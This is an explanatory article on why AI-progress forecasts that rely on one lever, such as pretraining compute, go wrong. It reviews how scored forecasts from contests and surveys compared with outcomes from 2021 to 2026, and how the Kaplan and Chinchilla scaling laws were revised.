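# Overconfidence in a single lever when forecasting AI progress

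## What a single-lever forecast is and how it can go wrong

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, or of how much they will change work, research or safety. Some forecasters collect expert judgements. Others take a measurable input, often the computing power used in training, project its growth some years ahead and work out what should result.

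A lever is an input or technique that people can adjust to change what AI systems do. A single-lever forecast depends almost entirely on one lever, while the forecaster holds everything else fixed or fills it in with a rough guess. Pure cases are rare. Even Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors forecast, which was based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, included assumptions about algorithms. A simple model has the advantage of being easy to check, but its omissions can make the forecast too high or too low.

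### The levers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute (computing resources), algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs behind progress in the most advanced systems. Much of the compute goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of data.

Researchers track pretraining with log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token of unseen text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a log-perplexity of ln 8, or about 2.08, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

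The data lever includes both quantity and quality. Algorithms matter because a better training method gets better performance from the same chips. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A program can do the scoring where answers are checkable, as in mathematics and coding. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a result. These two levers are hard to separate in practice because developers use RL to teach models to reason at length.

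Another lever is the software around a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements made after the initial training into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (code that lets a model plan and act over many steps), choosing among several candidate answers, and generating data for further training.

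Safety techniques are levers too. A developer may add a filter that blocks harmful output, or use RL to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The result might be measured as the share of harmful requests that still succeed, and a forecast of that share has the same structure as a forecast of a coding test score.

### Four steps from a lever to a forecast

Suppose a software firm wants to know what share of its bug reports an AI system will fix without help two years from now. Today's system scores 40% on a standard coding test and fixes 20% of the firm's real bugs. The forecaster picks pretraining compute as the lever and takes four steps.

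1. How far people will push the lever. The forecaster assumes that training compute will grow fourfold a year, so sixteenfold in two years. That makes four doublings.
2. The response curve, which is the relation between how far people push a lever and how much a measured result changes. Earlier models gained 3 points on the test per doubling. Four doublings add 12 points, and the score reaches 52%.
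3. The passage from test score to outcome. The system fixes half as large a share of real bugs as of test problems, so 52% on the test becomes 26% of bugs.
4. The assumption about all other inputs. Algorithms, thinking time and the surrounding software stay as they are.

The forecast is 26%, with a 90% interval of 23% to 29%. The forecaster based the interval's width on the scatter of earlier models around the response curve.

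Each step can fail separately. Even the past speed of a lever may be uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technological change, puts the growth of training compute in notable models at about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. But it also gives a 90% interval for 2022–2024, from the research organisation Epoch AI, of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Over two years, those rates compound to roughly twofold and 140-fold growth.

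Many response curves are straight only when the forecaster plots the lever on a logarithmic scale. If the lever is compute, each doubling then adds the same gain, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much compute as the last. Test scores also can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a curve that looks straight in the middle has to flatten at both ends.

The step from score to outcome usually has the least evidence behind it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that it is unclear how measurable quantities, such as loss and benchmark scores, relate to general intelligence. They also distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A forecaster can be right about one of these dates and decades off on another.

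The assumption that other inputs stay fixed is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the calculation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, finds it in a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of US tasks by wages, automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, and costs on the automated tasks would fall by about 15%. Erdil puts the resulting gain at around 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. He calls this reasonable for a technology that amounts to somewhat better language models, but objects to the assumption that the list of tasks AI can do will stay the same for a decade.

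That objection has limits. Erdil himself says that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems already do with some competence. His alternative, which starts from the computing needs of the human brain, also has very uncertain inputs. Still, he is right to focus on the task list, because better estimates of the other factors would not correct the error of treating it as fixed.

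### Two common yardsticks

Many forecasts use one of two measures instead of a single test score. One is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve for its chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

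ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With an illustrative β of 0.7, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the system can work alone for four hours, and doubling the horizon does not double the work that people can hand over.

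The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

Doubling the time horizon is harder at some task lengths than at others. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a forecaster who only counts doublings treats these two tenfold increases as equal.

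The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground and is harder to interpret. It places models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) is

score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%, so each further unit of capability adds less to the score. The fit uses many models and benchmarks at once to find the values that best match the known scores.

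*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch AI rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and 10 points is half the gap between those two models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity.

### When several levers move at once

Forecasters need a common unit to combine the effects of different levers, and they usually use compute. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that algorithms contribute a factor of 3, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. An informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic adds another factor of 3 for improvements after pretraining, which raises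 the total to about 40-fold. A forecaster who considered only physical compute would count just the 4.5-fold growth.

Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to the software around a model. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. In the invented case, where doubling compute adds 3 points, a new tool that adds 6 points has a compute-equivalent gain of fourfold.

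Multiplying factors in this way treats them as independent, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that gains from algorithms depend on scale, and that getting their full benefit takes ever more compute. If so, slower growth in compute would also shrink the algorithmic factor.

### Three different errors

Suppose two years have passed at the software firm. Training compute grew sixteenfold, as the forecaster assumed, and each doubling still added 3 points to the test score. But better algorithms helped as much as another fourfold increase in compute, and longer thinking and better software together helped as much as a further fourfold increase. The combined effect was equivalent to 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 times as much compute, or eight doublings. The test score rose by 24 points to 64%, and the system now fixes 32% of the firm's bugs.

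The forecast of 26%, with a range of 23% to 29%, was too low, and the range was too narrow to include the outcome. The forecaster was both overconfident and too pessimistic, although people often use "overconfident" to mean "too optimistic". The assumptions about the push, the response curve and the passage to real bugs were right, and only the assumption about the other levers was wrong.

A forecaster overestimates when the central forecast is higher than the outcome, and is overconfident when the stated range is too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside it more often than the forecaster said they would. Either can occur without the other. A colleague who had predicted 40%, with a range of 25% to 55%, would have overestimated the actual outcome of 32% by 8 points, but the outcome would still have been inside the range.

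One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a forecaster with well-calibrated 90% intervals still misses about one time in ten. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. Over twenty independent forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would expect two misses and would have eight or more only about four times in 10,000. But AI forecasts are seldom independent, because one new training method can push a dozen outcomes outside their intervals at once. Twenty AI forecasts may therefore provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones.

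The range in the invented case was narrow because its width came only from the response curve. If the forecaster had allowed the other levers to add anywhere from zero to six doublings, the central estimate would have run from 26% to 35%. With the same scatter of 3 points either way, the range would have been 23% to 38%, which includes the outcome of 32%.

Ranges need widening at the bottom as well as the top. Suppose the test score reaches 64%, but the remaining bugs are harder and the share of real bugs the system fixes is only a third of its test score. The outcome is then 21%, and the original forecast is overconfident and too high. If the ratio falls to 0.4 instead, the outcome is 26% and the forecast looks exactly right even though two of its four steps failed, so a single accurate forecast is weak evidence that the method is sound.

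The third error, misplaced credit, occurs when explaining past progress. An analyst sees that compute rose sixteenfold while the score rose 24 points, and concludes that each doubling of compute adds 6 points. The true figure is 3. The analyst then predicts that the next sixteenfold increase will add another 24 points, for a score of 88%. If the other levers stall, the gain is 12 points and the score is 76%, before accounting for any flattening near the top of the test. If the other levers keep improving at the old pace, the prediction may be about right, and the error stays hidden.

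This error is hard to avoid in real data because compute and algorithms have tended to improve together. Ho and colleagues try to separate them by comparing models from a family that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. They use the comparison to estimate the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute, then credit any improvement the slope doesn't explain to algorithms.

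The split depends heavily on that slope. Slopes from three generations of Llama models give central estimates of algorithmic progress of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. The flattest slope gives the highest estimate, because it attributes the most progress to algorithms, and Ho and colleagues trust that estimate least. When an algorithm helps only at large scale, part of the gain comes from compute and the algorithm jointly, so no percentage split between the two is correct.

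## How AI forecasts have scored against outcomes

Scored AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Forecasts of test scores and recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low. Forecasts of public concern and political change have more often been too high, and forecasts of when AI systems will match people at everything have more often been too early.

Most of the evidence on how AI forecasts have scored comes from contests and surveys that ask questions with a fixed date and a checkable result. The forecasters include AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists named for doing well on earlier questions, mainly about geopolitics.

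### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The third tested video recognition, and the fourth measured adversarial robustness, which is how often an image classifier still gives the right label after someone alters a picture to fool it.

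The entrants expected a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside their 90% ranges. Video recognition was about 2 points above forecast, and only robustness was below, at 66.6% against 70.4%. That 4-point shortfall, on one image test and within the entrants' range, is weak evidence for Steinhardt's worry that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly.

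The size of the MATH miss also depended partly on the question's closing date, as it can whenever progress comes in jumps. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model, and Google released the result on the day the question closed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the previous record at 7%, so if Google had released the result a day later, the forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of far too low.

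Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, did slightly better, while Hypermind's entrants again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

His MATH forecast drew partly on a list of separate improvements, such as better prompts, more data for fine-tuning and a larger model. He could easily imagine these adding 14 points in total, and the actual gain was about 18. He later estimated that 11 points came from a larger and better-trained base model and 8 from fine-tuning it on its own step-by-step solutions, less 1 point for using less mathematical data. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text. The breakdown is a guess, and two questions are too few to establish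 anyone's skill, but adding up several levers did bring him close to the actual gain.

Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of the outcomes were AI results: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

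Both superforecasters and experts overestimated carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

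People who expected fast progress came closer on 2025 benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of that year. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which human experts score 1, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Nobody had tested some of the strongest models of that December, which might have scored higher.

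Respondents underestimated AI performance on Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking competitions, by 20 points. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the respondents' written reasons. Some called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would attract scrutiny.

Forecasts were instead too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real problems in Python software. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Respondents had argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were optimising for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds the shortfall puzzling.

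The respondents' error may have come partly from misjudging the benchmark rather than the models. All the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of its problems. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set.

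AI improved at mathematics in 2026 faster than almost anyone had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was more than most of the panel expected, yet the best score reached 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, so the choice of forecaster can matter more than how recent the information is.

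AI researchers were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

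Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the new trend and the old one. He also missed that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores supports this second point. With a slope of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of capability and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. Extending a straight line through the first few low scores will therefore produce forecasts that are too low.

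### Revenue, compute and public reaction

Before 2023, forecasts of measures other than benchmarks mostly erred in the opposite direction. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of 69 resolved forecasts from a Metaculus tournament it had commissioned. For each question, the analyst checked where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, those positions are spread evenly across the distribution.

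Metaculus's forecasts were too low for benchmark results and too high for growth in compute and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology firms, were also slightly high, but chance could explain the error. When the analyst pooled all the questions, the errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias.

The analysis gives reasons to doubt that AI does well on tests while the rest of the world lags behind. Some of the compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

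Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling Epoch AI's figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting value explains about $3 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold.

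According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. But Todd finds that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

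Public concern about technology rose less than forecast. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Respondents who gave much higher figures had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to lead more people to name the issue.

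In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He overestimated the surge of AI propaganda and wrongly expected the internet to divide into ideological blocs. Nardo's explanation is that technical progress, unlike politics, follows trends that a forecaster can extend.

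The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions a year and grades its own predictions from the previous year. With half credit for partial successes, its predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on the AI industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment scores are based on four predictions each, so turning one miss into a hit would add 25 points.

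### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each result from the scenario's first year as a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. At that rate, the scenario's final stretch, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027.

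The 65% depends on how the graders weighted the results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 individual predictions concerned compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The components also differ a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified the scenario had a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- The speed-up of AI research from AI tools was behind schedule, mainly because the graders had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.
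- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
- The 80% time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of a central run of the project's own model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph it first published, which contained an error.

Todd, citing a later update from the project, puts the pace at 70% to 90% and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Even in this aggressive scenario, the largest AI company was earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

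Public statements provide the best evidence for the suspicion that forecasters expect too much. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) graded a dozen predictions about that year and judged nine of them to be overestimates. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One commentator expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of work.

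Taylor points out that this is a selected group, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Some of her verdicts also depend on interpretation. She marks Amodei's claim as false "in the relevant sense" because she rejects the number of lines as a measure.

Several of these predictions may have been early rather than wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which was about nine months too early if the proof announced in September 2026 holds up. Todd suggests that interpreting company leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked pretty well, even though those leaders have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. The State of AI Report likewise finds that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a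 single model within a year. It marked the prediction as a miss in 2024, but someone did later spend that much.

Bold forecasts can still be too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast, listed ten tasks and gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of the first five within the year and a 20% chance for each of the others. Several people she respects told her the list was probably somewhat too optimistic. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post from August, she estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast. Progress in practical organising was roughly on track, with AI still uncertain to manage planning a child's birthday party and far from planning a wedding for 100 guests. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours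 AI systems, and two AI models helped her with the scoring.

### Ranges that were too narrow

All of these comparisons concern the centre of a forecast. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, tested the width of forecasters' ranges before any outcome was known. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows their answers to a question about what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the result, at most half of the readers' intervals can contain it.

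Suppose half of the readers had answered 60% to 80% and the other half 85% to 95%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least half of the readers must be wrong. Anyone who was unsure could have answered 0% to 100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it would never be useful.

Prize money doesn't prevent overconfidence. In the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, when a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. With calibrated forecasts, outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. These forecasters were overconfident when they overestimated, as Hypermind's entrants had been when they underestimated MATH.

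Forecasts with similar medians can differ in quality. Steinhardt and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost the same median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024, about 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, so each forecast implied a 5% chance of a score above that level. A year later, Metaculus put the chance of a score above Steinhardt's 95th percentile at 7%, and above the experts' at about 15%. Steinhardt attributes the difference mainly to practice.

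An older survey, from 2016, did much better. In it, 352 AI experts gave 90% ranges for when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only one result had fallen outside those ranges by the time of the article. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't. The article expresses more doubt about a second survey, from 2022.

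### The misses by kind of quantity

The table groups the main results by what people were forecasting. For forecasts about the end of 2026, it gives the latest known value.

| Quantity | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests and mathematics** | | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind entrants, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind entrants, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
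| Adversarial robustness, June 2022 | Hypermind entrants, 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below |
| Benchmarks resolved by June 2023 | Metaculus users, tournament commissioned in 2019 | Various | Various | Above overall |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Achieved | Sooner |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Below |
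| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Below |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% | Above |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% | Above |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Far above |
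| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Above |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | Far sooner, if confirmed |
| **Revenue and use** | | | | |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far above |
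| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Above |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 4% | 5.7% | Above |
| **Other quantities** | | | | |
| Compute and number of papers, by June 2023 | Metaculus users | Various | Various | Below overall |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% | Below |
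| Overall pace of events in 2025 | AI 2027 | 100% | About 65% | Below |
| AI writing 90% of code | Amodei, 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Not by September 2025, on Taylor's reading | Later |

Outcomes exceeded forecasts most often where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and hacking. However, two separate forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, even though a program can check those answers too. Outside the laboratory, revenue and use at work exceeded forecasts, but public concern fell below them. The record no longer fits the contrast that Open Philanthropy's analysis suggested in 2023 between fast progress on tests and slow progress everywhere else.

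The rows of the table aren't independent. One model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best known score on both FrontierMath (from 2% to 24%) and SWE-bench Verified (from 55% to about 72%). Scoring before the deadline also biases the results toward underestimates, because a forecast for December 2026 can prove too low by April but can't prove too high until the end of the year. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. Taylor's list has the opposite bias, since she drew it from people willing to make bold claims in public.

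The sample supports only the narrow claim that, from 2021 to 2026, people in contests and surveys tended to underestimate AI systems on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. Raising every forecast to compensate would have worsened the errors on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The scores are also weak evidence about individual levers, because nearly all the questions were about the combined effect of all levers. Someone who underestimated progress on MATH could still have overestimated how much a larger model alone would help.

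## Pretraining scale: what was forecast and what it delivered

Pretraining has the best-measured response curve of any lever. Researchers can train hundreds of small models, fit a formula to their losses, and predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. People who forecast AI progress from pretraining have still made large errors. Some misjudged how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data, or how fast compute would grow. Others had the compute roughly right but misjudged what a model with lower loss could do.

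### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. A widely used form is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues proposed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, or log-perplexity, at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. It measures the model's size.
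- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and b playing the same two roles.

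The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 training runs off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,900, and dividing 482.01 by that gives a size penalty of 0.082. The same steps for the token count give a data penalty of 0.075. Adding both penalties to the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.974.

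Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If both grow by the same factor, ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many of each, since 3.16 × 3.16 is about 10.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | |
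| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 2.7%. Each further one removes about a third of the remaining distance to the floor, so the gains shrink while each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. With the original constants the first gain would have been 0.067, so a forecaster who trusted them would have expected too much from extra compute. Even the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, more than half the first gain under the corrected constants.

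The original fit was also overconfident. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.513, with an interval about 50 times as wide. By their calculation, an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The error occurred because the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early. The paper's practical advice still held because two other methods in it gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49.

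*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice still held after several changes to the method. Predicting far beyond the data is riskier. On one collection of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

### Too much compute spent on size

Two years before Chinchilla, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave developers different advice. It showed that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, over a range of more than a millionfold, and concluded that developers should spend additional compute "primarily on larger models". Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

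This small imbalance compounds as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the rule prescribes a model about 155 times as large but only about 6.5 times as much data, so tokens per parameter fall 24-fold. Developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet the developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

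Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then tested this at full scale with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

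The corrected constants give a predicted loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. As a rough estimate, a model with a balanced split between parameters and training data could have matched Gopher with about half the training compute, and it would also have needed much less compute to run.

Kaplan and colleagues' mistake came partly from how they handled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it during a run, and the loss falls further as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate had not yet come down. That made shorter training look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between model size and data. They had checked that the schedule made little difference for models trained until they stopped improving. But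 they advised stopping well before that point, and the check didn't cover such shorter runs.

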